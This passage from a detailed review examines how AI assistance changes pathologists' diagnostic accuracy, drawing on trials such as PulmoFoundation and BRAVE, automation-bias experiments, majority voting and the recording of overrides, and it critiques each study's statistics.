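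The trial's main result is an odds ratio of 2.31. The odds of a correct diagnosis are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so the raw percentages give

$$\frac{0.917/0.083}{0.832/0.168} \approx 2.2$$

The reported figure is slightly higher because it also adjusts for the round, the task and the reader's experience. The odds ratio of 2.31 here means that readers were right 1.1 times as often and wrong half as often, not that they were right 2.3 times as often. The study of the breast model BRAVE wrongly describes pathologists as "more than three times as likely to make a correct diagnosis", based on an odds ratio of 3.14, when their accuracy rose from 88.5% to 95.1%.

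The gain probably didn't come from readers remembering cases. In the first round, before anyone had seen a case twice, the individual results average 91.8% for the four readers with AI and 82.3% for the four without it. But the published confidence interval, 2.13 to 2.51, is too narrow for a study with eight readers. The calculation treats each reader's pair of answers as independent of the others, although all eight readers saw the same label on the same case. Another analysis by Guo and colleagues grouped the answers by reader and gave a wider interval, 2.03 to 2.63, but it still didn't account for the shared cases.

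Unusually, six of the paper's authors were also pathologist readers in the study, and at least one of them helped to design it and analyse the results. That is hard to reconcile with the statement that readers were blind to the study's hypotheses. A reader who hopes the AI will help may accept its labels more readily.

### BRAVE's reader study

*A Breast Vision Pathology Foundation Model for Real-world Clinical Utility* used nearly the same design, with eight pathologists, half of them junior, and four weeks between rounds. It shares several authors with the PulmoFoundation trial, so the two results aren't fully independent. The readers examined 100 biopsies and 100 frozen sections for cancer. They also judged whether any invasive cancer was left in 39 surgical specimens from patients who had already had chemotherapy. Frozen sections had a ten-minute limit to imitate the pressure of an operation,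 and nobody ran out of time.

Balanced accuracy averaged 88.5% without AI and 95.1% with it. The AI also caused some errors. Pathologists who had been right alone were wrong with AI in 2.1% of frozen-section readings and 2.2% of readings of post-chemotherapy specimens. In both tasks, the AI corrected about four errors for every one it caused.

### Pathologists with AI against the AI alone

Both studies also scored the AI by itself. The lung figures below are plain accuracy and the breast figures are balanced accuracy.

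| Task | Pathologists alone | AI alone | Pathologists with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung biopsy, primary or metastatic | 79.7% | 97.7% | 89.3% |
| Lung frozen section, benign or malignant | 76.8% | 98.0% | 88.0% |
| Type of lung cancer | 90.1% | 98.9% | 95.1% |
| Organ of origin | 78.4% | 95.6% | 90.1% |
| Breast biopsy, benign or malignant | 88.4% | 100% | 97.5% |
| Breast frozen section, benign or malignant | 90.0% | 95.5% | 95.9% |
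| Breast cancer left after chemotherapy | 87.0% | 87.8% | 91.8% |

AI improved the pathologists' accuracy on all seven tasks, but on five of them the AI alone was more accurate than the pathologists using it. Pathologists with AI were clearly more accurate than the AI alone only on the specimens taken after chemotherapy, where the AI and the pathologists were about equally accurate on their own. That result is based on 39 cases.

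Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a meta-analysis of 106 experiments from many fields. On average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. Combinations tended to do better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate.

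The published counts from the PulmoFoundation trial show where the accuracy was lost.

| AI's label | Reader without AI | Readings | Right with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 4,347 | 4,327 (99.5%) |
| Right | Wrong | 797 | 473 (59%) |
| Wrong | Right | 34 | 22 (65%) |
| Wrong | Wrong | 86 | 4 (5%) |

To be more accurate than the AI, pathologists have to reject its wrong labels more often than its right ones. They ended with the right answer despite a wrong label 26 times, and with a wrong answer despite a right label 344 times. Most of the errors that remained with AI assistance therefore came from pathologists not following correct labels. They also ended with the AI's wrong answer in 93 of the 120 readings where its label was wrong, but the AI was wrong so seldom that this had little effect on overall accuracy.

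Showing readers the model's confidence might have helped. All 15 cases that the AI got wrong were among the 242 in which it was least confident. It made no errors in the other 416, but readers using the AI still got 5 or 6% of those wrong, and these errors made up more than half of the 344 correct AI answers that readers rejected. Guo and colleagues sorted the cases by confidence afterwards and never showed it to the readers, so nobody knows how they would have used it.

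These results do not show that the AI should diagnose these patients alone, because each task gave it a short list of answers that always included the correct one. A pathologist reading a real lung specimen also has to notice any infection, second tumour or mislabelled slide.

### How accurate the AI has to be

The table also allows a rough estimate of when an AI would start to do harm. Let $u$ be the reader's accuracy alone and $a$ the AI's accuracy, and suppose that their errors are independent. If the AI is right and the reader would have been wrong, the reader improves 59% of the time. If the AI is wrong and the reader would have been right, the reader gets worse 35% of the time. Leaving out the rare changes when the two agree, the net gain is

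$$0.59\,a(1-u) - 0.35\,(1-a)u$$

Assistance improves the accuracy of a reader who is right 83% of the time as long as the AI is right more than about 75% of the time. For a reader who is right 91% of the time, like the senior pathologists in the trial, the AI has to be right about 86% of the time. A tool with accuracy between these two thresholds could therefore make a trainee more accurate but a specialist less accurate.

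The 35% comes from only 34 readings, and pathologists would probably come to trust a less accurate AI less. The AI's errors in the trial also weren't independent of the readers'. Readers alone had been wrong in 86 of the 120 readings where the AI was wrong, so its advice could turn a correct reading into a wrong one in only the other 34. An AI with the same overall accuracy that failed on easy cases, for instance because of a new scanner, could cause more errors.

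### Who gains most

Junior pathologists gained 12.5 percentage points in the PulmoFoundation trial and senior ones 4.4. In the BRAVE study, junior pathologists gained 10 points and senior ones 3.1. Both papers suggest that AI can narrow the gap in expertise. The gap did narrow in both studies, but mainly because the junior pathologists had more errors to correct.

| | Errors without AI | Errors with AI | Share of errors removed |
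|---|---|---|---|
| PulmoFoundation, junior | 24.4% | 11.9% | 51% |
| PulmoFoundation, senior | 9.2% | 4.8% | 48% |
| BRAVE, junior | 17.0% | 7.0% | 59% |
| BRAVE, senior | 6.0% | 2.9% | 52% |

Every group made about half as many errors with AI. In both studies, the junior pathologists with AI were still slightly less accurate than the senior ones without it, so a laboratory couldn't have used the software to replace its experienced staff.

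AI assistance seems to help more with difficult cases than with easy ones, though the published figures exaggerate the difference. Guo and colleagues sorted the cases by how many readers had got them wrong without AI. Accuracy rose from 60.4% to 80.1% on the hardest third and fell from 99.2% to 99.1% on the easiest third. But accuracy on the easiest third had almost no room to rise, and on the hardest third it would have risen on a second reading even without AI, because some of the unaided errors were slips that the reader wouldn't have repeated.

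The mitosis study by Simmat and colleagues avoids this problem because it sorted slides by a reference score that three experts had agreed on. Two junior pathologists scored 50 breast cancer slides from 1 (few mitoses) to 3 (many), with and without AI. With AI, one reader's accuracy rose from 62% to 76% and the other's from 64% to 78%.

| Experts' score | Slides | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with AI |
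|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 | 95% | 95% |
| 2 | 9 | 6% | 33% |
| 3 | 12 | 29% | 67% |

The whole gain came from slides with more mitoses. Unaided readers were barely more accurate than if they had given every slide a score of 1, which would have been right 58% of the time. Helping them find the part of the tumour with the most mitoses made a real difference, but with AI they still got two-thirds of the score-2 slides wrong. The experts also had trouble, initially disagreeing on 17 of the 50 slides.

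### Agreement can rise faster than accuracy

Agreement among the eight PulmoFoundation readers rose from a kappa of 0.55 to 0.76 with AI assistance. Readers who all see the same label tend to give the same answer, whether or not it is right. Accuracy also rose because the label was nearly always right, but a weaker AI can increase agreement without improving accuracy.

Lami, Ozasa and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Interstitial Lung Disease Diagnoses Through Multimodal AI Integration*, studied usual interstitial pneumonia, a pattern of lung scarring with a poor outlook that even specialists often disagree about. Their AI combines tissue slides with CT scans. Four general pathologists diagnosed 69 cases from the same slides and scans, then saw the AI's result and could change their answers. The reference standard was the consensus of 11 specialists.

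| | Before the AI | After the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa among the four pathologists | 0.273 | 0.737 |
| Kappa between each pathologist and the specialists | 0.278 to 0.53 | 0.474 to 0.602 |

The four ended up agreeing with each other much more than with the specialists, as would happen if they had moved towards the AI's answers. In a larger set that included these cases, the AI agreed with one specialist 82% of the time, a kappa of roughly 0.65. If all four had copied the AI, their kappa with each other would have been 1, and their kappa with the specialists would probably have been close to 0.65.

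The pathologists' diagnoses moved closer to the specialists', which helps hospitals that have no specialists. But their confidence grew faster than their accuracy. Before using the AI, they were highly confident in about 10% of cases; afterwards, three of the four were highly confident in about half. The AI also leaned towards finding the disease, with a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 73%. Some of the pathologists' new agreement with each other may therefore be on the same false alarms, which a laboratory that measured only agreement would have counted as an improvement.

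Scoring immune cells in melanoma raises a similar problem. A high number of these cells in and around the tumour is a good sign for the patient. Pathology in Practice's *AI improves pathologists' interpretation of tissue samples* describes a study by Aung, Liu and colleagues (2025) in which 98 people assessed 60 tissue sections. One group, all experienced pathologists, estimated the number of cells by eye. The other group, which included pathologists and researchers from other professions, used AI software that counted the cells for them. The AI group's scores were much more consistent and matched patients' outcomes better.

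The match with outcomes is stronger evidence than the consistency, because outcomes don't depend on any pathologist's opinion, while people given the same count will agree almost automatically. The groups differed in profession as well as in AI use, so the study doesn't show how much the software would improve a given pathologist. It does suggest that counting by software works better than estimating by eye, regardless of who reports the count.

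### Studies that found little or no gain

Taniyama, Kuraoka and colleagues (2026), in *Development of an artificial intelligence-based computer-aided detection system*, tested software that shades suspicious areas on stomach biopsies. Five pathologists classified 199 samples without the AI, reviewing each one again with it immediately after their first answer. Sensitivity rose from 92.0% to 93.0%, or five more cancers found in 500 readings of malignant samples. Specificity fell from 94.7% to 94.3%, or two more false alarms in 495 readings of benign samples. Either change could be due to chance.

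Having pathologists read a case unaided and then immediately again with AI requires no washout period and isolates what the AI adds at that moment. But people tend to stick with an answer they have just given, so this design may understate the software's effect in a concurrent read. It can also overstate the benefit if readers treat their first answer as provisional because they know AI help will follow, as one reader in Articulate Pro did.

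The pathologists could have gained more from the software than they did. At its strictest setting, it marked up to 92% of the cancers in nearly the same set of samples and marked nothing in the benign ones. The pathologists mostly missed cancers in samples where tumour filled less than 30% of the tissue, and the second look helped in those same samples. Taniyama and colleagues are now running a larger study with eight pathologists and more than 700 samples.

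For lymph nodes, Vazzano, Challa and colleagues (2026), in *AI for pathologists*, found no gain in accuracy from AI assistance. They tested the Visiopharm software from the CONFIDENT-B trial on metastases from 15 organ systems. Its developers had trained it on breast and colon cancer. Six readers reviewed 172 slides three times, at least two weeks apart.

| | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Mean time per slide |
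|---|---|---|---|
| H&E only | 93.32% | 88.65% | 54.7 seconds |
| H&E with AI | 93.31% | 89.13% | 42.1 seconds |
| H&E with IHC | 97.28% | 95.41% | 26.2 seconds |

Vazzano and colleagues conclude that the software saves time without reducing accuracy. The time saving is uncertain, because all the readers used H&E alone in the first round, AI in the second and IHC in the third. They may have been faster in the second round partly because they had seen the slides before. The lack of gain in accuracy is more convincing, because the study favoured the AI. Practice should have helped readers in the second round, and the reference standard was based partly on the AI's own map. IHC, which laboratories already have, was faster to read and apparently more accurate, though it costs more and the stain takes time to prepare.

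### Why routine work may benefit less

Case sets that are harder than routine work leave more errors for an AI to correct. All the frozen sections in the PulmoFoundation trial were ones that pathologists had reported with some uncertainty during the operation. The gains in the trial were 19.6 points for hard cases, 5.9 for intermediate cases and −0.1 for easy cases. If those gains held in a laboratory where 5% of cases were hard, 15% intermediate and 80% easy, the overall gain would be 1.8 points instead of the trial's 8.5.

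Readers in these studies also work with less information and help than they normally have. About half of the 100 breast biopsies in the BRAVE study were benign, and the AI corrected false calls of cancer in 6.6% of all readings. So without AI, the pathologists had called at least 13% of the benign biopsies malignant. Few hospitals would tolerate that error rate, but these readers had only H&E slides and could not order other stains or ask a colleague. Those checks would normally catch some of the errors that the AI corrected. In the Articulate Pro study, specialists who had all their usual help found nearly every cancer before seeing the AI's output.

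The AI may be less accurate in routine use as well. BRAVE made no errors on the study's 100 biopsies, but it gave some cancers very low scores when its developers ran it on later patients. In earlier tests on biopsies, PulmoFoundation and four general models all separated primary from metastatic tumours perfectly, although the trial's pathologists scored only 80% on the same question. The models may have detected a tumour difference that is hard for people to see, or they may have relied on some other difference between the two groups of slides, such as when the laboratory stained or scanned them. On surgical specimens, PulmoFoundation's AUC for this question was 0.989 at the hospital that supplied its training cases but 0.902 and 0.869 at two others, so pathologists at those two hospitals would see more wrong labels than the trial's readers did.

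Two more randomised trials, registered at ClinicalTrials.gov as NCT07291362 and NCT07408167, are under way. Another trial that randomises the order of reading would share most of the problems above. A trial that randomly assigns each patient's case to reporting with or without AI would measure the effect with the usual stains, colleagues and mix of cases. It would have to be large, because most routine diagnoses are already right. If pathologists get 2% of cases wrong and AI halves that rate, a trial needs about 2,300 cases in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Someone who hasn't seen the AI's output would have to establish the correct diagnosis for all 4,600.

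## When pathologists follow wrong advice

The AI in the PulmoFoundation trial was rarely wrong, so the pathologists using it had few chances to be misled. When the software is less accurate, safety depends on how often pathologists abandon a correct judgment because the AI disagrees.

### How wrong advice causes errors

Suppose 18% of the cells in a piece of tissue are tumour cells and the AI estimates 40%. A pathologist who barely looks at the tissue and enters 40% shows automation bias. Another estimates the percentage but starts from the AI's figure, adjusts too little and enters 30%. This is *anchoring*, and psychologists have found that even an irrelevant number can cause it. A third already believes the figure is about 35%, takes the AI's 40% as support and stops looking. This is *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

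All three pathologists end up with a figure that is too high, so their final answers don't show what went wrong. Researchers also need to know what each pathologist thought before seeing the AI's estimate.

Psychologists also distinguish between accepting a false finding (a *commission error*) and missing something because the software didn't flag it (an *omission error*). A pathologist who agrees when the software wrongly outlines inflamed tissue as cancer makes a commission error. The xPath participants who missed features while checking the software's boxes made omission errors. Checking the marked tissue more carefully can prevent commission errors but not omission errors.

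### The weight of advice

When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far the advice moved it. For a first estimate $I$, advice $A$ and a final estimate $F$, the weight of advice is

$$\frac{F - I}{A - I}$$

A pathologist who first estimates 20% tumour cells, sees the AI's estimate of 40% and settles on 30% has given the AI's advice a weight of (30 − 20)/(40 − 20) = 0.5.

That change can matter to the patient. Molecular tests need a minimum share of tumour cells, because DNA from normal cells dilutes the tumour's DNA. For direct DNA sequencing, Rosbach and colleagues use a threshold of 25%. If the true figure is 18%, the pathologist's original estimate of 20% was correctly below the threshold, but the final 30% is above it. The laboratory may then test a sample with too little tumour and miss a mutation, leading to the wrong treatment.

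In this example, any weight above 0.25 takes the estimate over the threshold. People give advice from other people an average weight of about 0.3, according to research that Rosbach and colleagues cite, and family doctors who used an algorithm to assess cancer risk gave its advice a weight of 0.54. So a pathologist could make this mistake without being unusually trusting.

A weight of 0.5 doesn't by itself show bias, because averaging the two estimates is sensible if the adviser is as accurate as the pathologist and makes independent errors. The problem is when people give bad advice the same weight as good advice.

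The formula has no answer when the advice equals the first estimate, and it can give values below 0 or above 1. Rosbach and colleagues therefore use a version that always lies between 0 and 1:

$$\frac{|F - I|}{|F - A| + |F - I|}$$

This version doesn't distinguish between moving towards the AI's estimate and moving away from it. A pathologist who drops from 20% to 0% after seeing the AI's 40% scores 0.33, the same as one who moves a third of the way towards 40%.

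### An experiment with tumour cell percentages

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, published in March 2026, Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology professionals to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 image patches. Twenty-five were pathologists, and 15 of the 28 had more than 15 years of experience. They worked without AI first, then repeated the task with it two weeks later. The AI was a real cell detector trained on one collection of breast cancer images. The test images came from that collection and two others, and included bowel cancers. The detector was very accurate on about half of the test images and made substantial errors on the rest.

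Half the readings in each round had a 10-second limit. The image blurred after 7.5 seconds, but participants could still enter an answer after time ran out.

| | No time limit | 10-second limit |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI (percentage points) | 13.55 | 15.29 |
| Average error with AI | 11.74 | 12.23 |
| Average weight of advice (0-to-1 version) | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Negative consultations | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
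| Average error in negative consultations | 19.42 | 27.79 |

The AI reduced the average error. But in 38 of the 560 assisted readings, a participant who had first been on the correct side of the 25% threshold followed the AI to the wrong side, which is called a negative consultation. Participants followed it from the wrong side to the correct one in only 29 readings. So when people changed sides to agree with the AI, it did slightly more harm than good, though the difference could easily be due to chance. The average error could still fall because most improvements in an estimate don't affect the choice of test. For example, moving from 50% to 65% on an image with 70% tumour cells reduces the error by 15 points, but both estimates are far above the threshold.

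Time pressure didn't make negative consultations more frequent, but the errors in them were about 8 points larger. That difference could be chance, because each group had only 19 readings and the errors varied widely. Participants also gave the AI slightly more weight under time pressure, and the statistical evidence for this is stronger (p = 0.017). A countdown on each image differs from the pressure in a real laboratory, which comes from the number of cases waiting.

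The experiment had no group that repeated the task without AI, so it is hard to tell how many of the 38 changes the AI caused. Pathologists' estimates vary from one day to the next. Someone who estimated 22% in the first round might have estimated 27% two weeks later anyway, and if the AI was also wrong, this would count as a negative consultation. Some of the 29 helpful changes may also have happened without the AI's influence, and practice could explain part of the fall in average error.

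Participants could partly tell good advice from bad. In a statistical model of their final estimates, the AI's figure had a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than their own first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. The true difference between these weights is probably smaller, because pathologists whose first estimate was unusually far off would tend to get closer to the truth on a second look, and so closer to a good AI estimate, even if they ignored the AI.

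More experienced participants gave the AI less weight. The estimated difference in weight between those with under 5 years of experience and those with over 15 was about 0.18. Giving the AI less weight would protect experienced participants from bad advice, but they would also benefit less from good advice. Participants who felt more confident in an answer they gave with AI had relied on it more, though agreeing with the AI may have caused their confidence rather than resulted from it.

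Every AI estimate came with explanations. The screen showed a typical cell that the model had classified as tumour and another that it had classified as normal, and participants could display coloured dots on the cells it had counted. The dots could have helped them notice when the AI had counted inflammatory cells as tumour. But no participant saw the AI's estimate alone, so the experiment can't show whether the explanations reduced the errors or added to them.

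### What the 7% figure leaves out

Rosbach and colleagues divide the 38 negative consultations by all 560 assisted readings and report an automation bias rate of about 7%. But a negative consultation is possible only when the pathologist was right at first and the AI is wrong. Including the other readings lowers the rate, though they provide no evidence of how pathologists respond to wrong advice. A more accurate AI would therefore lower the rate even if pathologists followed its remaining errors just as often.

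The PulmoFoundation trial shows how much the denominator matters. Guo and colleagues published enough detail to calculate three rates from the same readings:

| What the rate measures | Readings | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnoses lost to a wrong label, among all readings | 12 of 5,264 | 0.2% |
| Right diagnoses lost to a wrong label, where the reader was right alone and the label was wrong | 12 of 34 | 35% |
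| Final diagnoses that matched a wrong label, among all wrong labels | 93 of 120 | 78% |

The 0.2% is low mainly because the AI was rarely wrong. The 78% is too alarming, because in 81 of those 93 readings the pathologist had also been wrong without AI. A laboratory that wants to know what will happen when its software is wrong needs the middle figure.

*Stuck on Suggestions* doesn't give this conditional rate, but it could be calculated from the participants' individual answers in the supplement. The published figures give a rough lower limit. Each image had 28 assisted readings. If the AI was on the wrong side of the threshold for 10 of the 20 images, the rate is at least 38 out of 280, or 14%. If it was wrong for only 5, the rate is at least 38 out of 140, or 27%. Both figures assume that every first estimate for those images was correct, so the true rate would be higher if some were wrong.

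Rosbach and colleagues' 7% rate of automation bias is within the 6% to 11% range from earlier studies in other medical specialties. They take this as a sign that automation bias is similar across settings, but that argument is weak if those rates also depend on how often each system was wrong.

The 7% is also easy to misread. Casu (2026), in *Five Strategies Against the AI Complacency Trap*, describes it as 7 of every 100 cases in which the pathologist was right at first, which would be a different and much more useful statistic. Casu is the chief medical officer of a company that sells AI software for pathology.

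### Wrong advice about liver cancer

In *Impact of a deep learning assistant on the histopathologic classification*, Kiani, Uyumazturk and colleagues (2020) directly studied what happens when the AI is wrong. They tested software that tells apart the two most common cancers that start in the liver, hepatocellular carcinoma and cholangiocarcinoma. Surgeons often treat hepatocellular carcinoma with a liver transplant, but cholangiocarcinoma often rules a transplant out.

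Eleven pathologists diagnosed 80 slides with and without the software, at least two weeks apart. To use it, they chose and uploaded a patch of tumour, and it returned a probability for each cancer and a heatmap. Their accuracy was 89.8% without the software and 91.4% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. The software alone was right 84.2% of the time.

This small overall change hid two large effects in opposite directions.

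| Tumour grade | Without AI, all slides | With correct advice | With wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 91.7% | 98.2% | 65.4% |
| 3 (least like normal tissue) | 76.0% | 94.7% | 31.0% |

The columns aren't a fair comparison because they cover different slides, and a slide that the software gets wrong may also be hard for people. The 31.0% also comes from only about 35 readings. Kiani and colleagues therefore compared assisted and unassisted readings of the slides that the software got wrong, and found that wrong advice cut the odds of a correct diagnosis to about a quarter. A pathologist who would get 80% of such slides right without assistance would get about 50% right with the wrong advice. Correct advice multiplied the odds by 4.3.

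Wrong advice worsened the performance of every experience group, including the specialists in digestive and liver disease. So experience may make pathologists rely less on an AI, as Rosbach and colleagues found, without making them immune to its errors.

The abstract also reports a significant gain in accuracy (p = 0.045) among nine of the 11 pathologists. This isn't convincing, because the gain appears only when the other two are excluded. They didn't fit the study's experience categories, but their accuracy fell from 96.9% to 93.1% with the software.

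### When the AI shares the pathologist's mistake

Counts of negative consultations leave out cases where the pathologist was already wrong and the AI agreed. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) studied these cases. It matches *Stuck on Suggestions* in the number and make-up of its participants, its images and its design, so it is almost certainly a second analysis of the same experiment and not independent evidence.

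In the first analysis, participants' final estimates were closer to the AI's when their initial estimates had been closer to it, but this doesn't prove confirmation bias. On average, the final gap between participant and AI was about 61% of the original gap. Someone who always moved 39% of the way towards the advice, whatever it was, would produce the same pattern.

Rosbach and colleagues recognised this problem and compared how much weight participants gave the AI in two groups of readings. In both groups, the participant's first and final estimates were each more than 5 percentage points from the truth. In the first group (78 readings), the AI's estimate was within 15 points of the participant's and wrong in the same direction. In the second (139 readings), the AI's estimate was more than 15 points from the participant's.

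In a study by Rosbach and colleagues, participants gave the AI's advice a weight of 0.60 when it was close to their own mistaken estimate and 0.43 when it wasn't. They were also more confident when it was close, at 3.87 compared with 3.24 on a five-point scale. The researchers conclude that the AI caused confirmation bias.

The difference in confidence is plausible, but the evidence for a difference in weights is weaker than it appears. When two estimates are close together, it is hard to tell which one a person followed. The weight of 0.60 has a standard error of 0.17, as large as the gap between the two weights, so the gap could be due to chance. The comparison also excludes every reading in which the participant ended up close to the truth, including those where the participant resisted the AI.

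Under time pressure, pathologists' reliance on the AI was slightly less closely linked to whether it agreed with them. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that rushed pathologists follow the AI either way.

Tissue that is hard for the pathologist is often hard for the software too, so the software's agreement should raise the pathologist's confidence less than agreement from an independent second opinion would. A laboratory that reviews only the cases where they disagree won't find the errors they share.

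### Judging before seeing the AI

The most common proposal is to have pathologists record a diagnosis before they see the AI's. Casu recommends it as a plausible way to protect independent judgment. A second read follows this order and gives the laboratory an initial diagnosis to compare with the final one.

In the two studies where pathologists committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, they changed few of their answers on stomach biopsies but many on lung scarring. So committing first doesn't reliably stop people from following the AI. Neither study also had pathologists read the same cases with the AI visible from the start, so we can't tell from them whether the order makes a difference.

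A recorded first answer also isn't always independent, because the pathologist may have been counting on the AI's help, as one was in the study by Browning and colleagues. If the first answer is wrong, committing to it may make the pathologist more willing to accept the same mistake from the AI.

People who have committed to an answer may also reject good advice. In the endoscopy study *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, doctors assessed Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. In 16% of cases they disregarded correct AI advice and got the diagnosis wrong. They used correct advice to fix a wrong first decision in only 8%. Experts were more likely than non-experts to switch from a correct decision to a wrong one even though the AI was right. Endoscopists work with live video rather than still tissue, so the percentages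 may not apply to pathologists, but a remedy that only makes people more sceptical of AI could do harm.

### Majority votes

Another option is to ask several pathologists. In *Majority Voting of Doctors Improves Appropriateness of AI Reliance in Pathology*, Gu, Yang and colleagues (2024) had 32 people from ten US medical centres look for mitoses in 48 images of meningioma, first without AI and several months later with it. The participants included specialists, general pathologists, residents and four medical students. The reference standard drew on an antibody stain for dividing cells, so it didn't depend only on how the cells looked in H&E.

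The study measured how often people kept a right answer when the AI was wrong, a rate that *Stuck on Suggestions* doesn't report. This rate covers both commission errors, where a participant accepted a false box, and omission errors, where a participant dropped a real mitosis that the AI hadn't marked. Individual participants kept the right answer in 73.5% of these cases and gave it up in about 26%.

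Gu and colleagues then drew random groups of participants and kept only the mitoses that more than half of each group had reported.

| | One person with AI | Vote of three | Vote of five | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept a right answer when the AI was wrong | 73.5% | 96.4% | 96.8% | |
| Corrected a wrong answer when the AI was right | 77.9% | 85.2% | 86.6% | |
| Reported mitoses that were real | 82.4% | 90.2% | 92.4% | 96.1% |
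| Real mitoses found | 81.7% | 84.3% | 85.0% | 84.1% |

Voting works when different people make different mistakes. The AI's false boxes led more participants to report a mitosis, but for most of those boxes fewer than half did, so a majority vote would have rejected them.

The jump from 73.5% to 96.4% is larger than voting alone would be expected to produce. If each of three people independently loses a right answer with probability 0.265, the chance that at least two of them lose it is

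$$3(0.265)^2(0.735) + (0.265)^3 \approx 0.17$$

so the group should keep about 83% of its right answers. The scoring probably explains part of the rest. A group's score covers only cases where the majority was right without AI, and these are likely to be easier than the cases that one person happened to get right.

The gains in accuracy were also smaller. The share of reported mitoses that were real rose significantly only with groups of five or more, and the share of real mitoses found didn't rise significantly at any group size. Groups of three or five using the AI found about as many mitoses as the AI did alone and reported more false ones. The members of each group never met, so the study didn't test what happens when a senior colleague speaks first.

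Each participant spent about 23 minutes on the 48 images with AI, so having three people vote would take about 70 minutes of pathologists' time. Few laboratories could spare that much time for routine work. Gu and colleagues suggest small groups for cases where both the AI's and the pathologists' confidence is high, and larger groups where the AI's confidence is low or people often make mistakes.

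### Warnings, prompts and training

The participants in the voting study lost those right answers even though the screen always showed a warning to rely on their own judgment. The study had no comparison group without the warning, so it can't show whether the warning helped, but a permanent warning is not enough. Participants could also right-click on any AI box to see the evidence for it. They did this for about 15% of the boxes and looked for about four seconds each time, and 14 of the 29 who used the AI never did it. Casu's first recommendation is to require explanations, but these won't protect pathologists who don't open them.

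Eight of the 29 kept the AI switched off most of the time and turned it on briefly for each image, though nobody had told them to. Comparing their errors with the others' would be an easy first test of whether it helps to judge an image before seeing the AI's output.

Casu also recommends labelling AI findings "for review" instead of "confirmed", and prompting pathologists to check again when they disagree with the AI. This prompt depends on pathologists recording an answer before they see the AI's output. Otherwise, a pathologist who has already moved towards the AI's answer no longer disagrees with it, and no prompt appears. Even then, the prompt won't appear when the pathologist and the AI make the same mistake. A laboratory could add prompts for a random sample of cases where the two agree, which would also show how often both are wrong.

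Another proposal is to train pathologists on cases the AI is known to get wrong. This makes sense, because a pathologist who knows that a tool confuses inflammatory cells with mitoses knows what to check. But Casu gives no trial results for it, and Gu and colleagues cite research in other fields in which teaching people about AI improved their accuracy only slightly. Training mostly on AI errors could also teach pathologists to distrust a tool that is usually right. In the PulmoFoundation trial, pathologists made far more wrong diagnoses by rejecting correct labels than by accepting wrong ones.

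Researchers could test training or prompts by randomly assigning some pathologists to receive them, then giving everyone the same cases with a known mix of correct and wrong AI advice. They would need to report how often each group kept a right answer despite wrong advice and how often it changed a wrong answer after correct advice. If only the first rate improves, the training or prompts may just have made pathologists ignore the AI.

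### Loss of skill

Some experts fear that pathologists who rely on AI for years will become worse at reading slides without it. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026), a paper on AI for bone marrow samples, argues that reviewers could gradually lose the ability to catch the system's errors. Laboratories adopt these tools partly because they are short of experts, so their staff have little time to practise without them.

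It is reasonable to worry that relying on AI will weaken pathologists' diagnostic skills, but there is little evidence of this in pathology. *Harnessing artificial intelligence for prostate cancer management*, a review, cites a small study in which pathologists trusted AI regardless of its accuracy, and raises the question of whether dependence could weaken their skills. The study did not measure skill. Casu writes that researchers have documented loss of skill in radiology, colonoscopy and pathology, but names no study. Even good evidence from colonoscopy would have to be applied to pathology with care, because finding a polyp on moving video while steering a camera is a different skill from reading a slide.

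None of the experiments on wrong advice measured loss of skill, which would show up as worse unaided reading after long use. The experiments lasted weeks or months, and a pathologist who follows bad advice while using the software may still read well without it. A laboratory could check for loss of skill by testing its pathologists without AI before it adopts a tool and every year afterwards, using a new set of cases of similar difficulty each time. It would need to compare the results with those of pathologists who don't use the tool, since skills also change with age, workload and the mix of cases. Residents need a separate comparison, because those who train with AI from the start may never acquire the skill.

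## Overrides, records and responsibility

A pathologist who rejects a wrong AI finding protects that patient, but other patients benefit only if someone records the correction and uses it. Some software learns from corrections immediately, which carries other risks.

### Where a rejected finding goes

In this invented case, software outlines 2 millimetres of a prostate core as Grade Group 1 cancer and adds a positive core to the draft report. The pathologist zooms in and sees glands shrunken by atrophy, a benign change that can look like cancer. A stain shows basal cells around them, so the pathologist rejects the outline. The positive core, the grade and the tumour length then disappear from the draft. When the viewer prompts for a reason, the pathologist picks "benign mimic" from a short list and issues the report as benign.

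Real products may require less. Ibex's Galen Second Read, since renamed Ibex Prostate Detect, checks prostate biopsies that a pathologist has already called benign. The FDA (2025) cleared it for a procedure in which the pathologist can confirm a flag, reject it or look for more information. A rejection requires no further action, and the pathologist may enter the diagnosis in a different system. A laboratory could therefore follow this procedure exactly and have no record of why a pathologist rejected a flag.

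If the model doesn't update during use, the pathologist's rejection won't change it, but the correction may reach a later version through the signed report. Albert (2022) quotes Juan Retamero, then medical director of Paige, as saying that the company's prostate model "learns from whatever the pathologist put in the report". A benign report signed today could therefore become a training label in a few years. But that label would apply to the whole slide and wouldn't identify the atrophic glands as what the old version got wrong.

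### A classifier that learns while the pathologist works

*A pathologist-AI collaboration framework for enhancing diagnostic accuracies and efficiencies* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes nuclei.io, a Stanford tool that learns from a pathologist's labels during use. One of the two tasks used to test it was finding plasma cells, a type of immune cell, in biopsies of the womb lining. Plasma cells there suggest chronic endometritis, an inflammation that can affect fertility. They are small, round and blue, and The Stanford Daily's *AI meets pathology* (2024) describes them as mixed in with thousands of similar-looking cells.

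Labelling cells at random would waste most of the pathologist's effort. If 50 of 10,000 nuclei belong to plasma cells, 100 randomly chosen nuclei would probably include none. In *active learning*, the software chooses which cells the pathologist should label next. A common version works like this:

1. The software finds every nucleus on the slide and turns each into a list of numbers.
2. The pathologist labels a few plasma cells and a few other cells.
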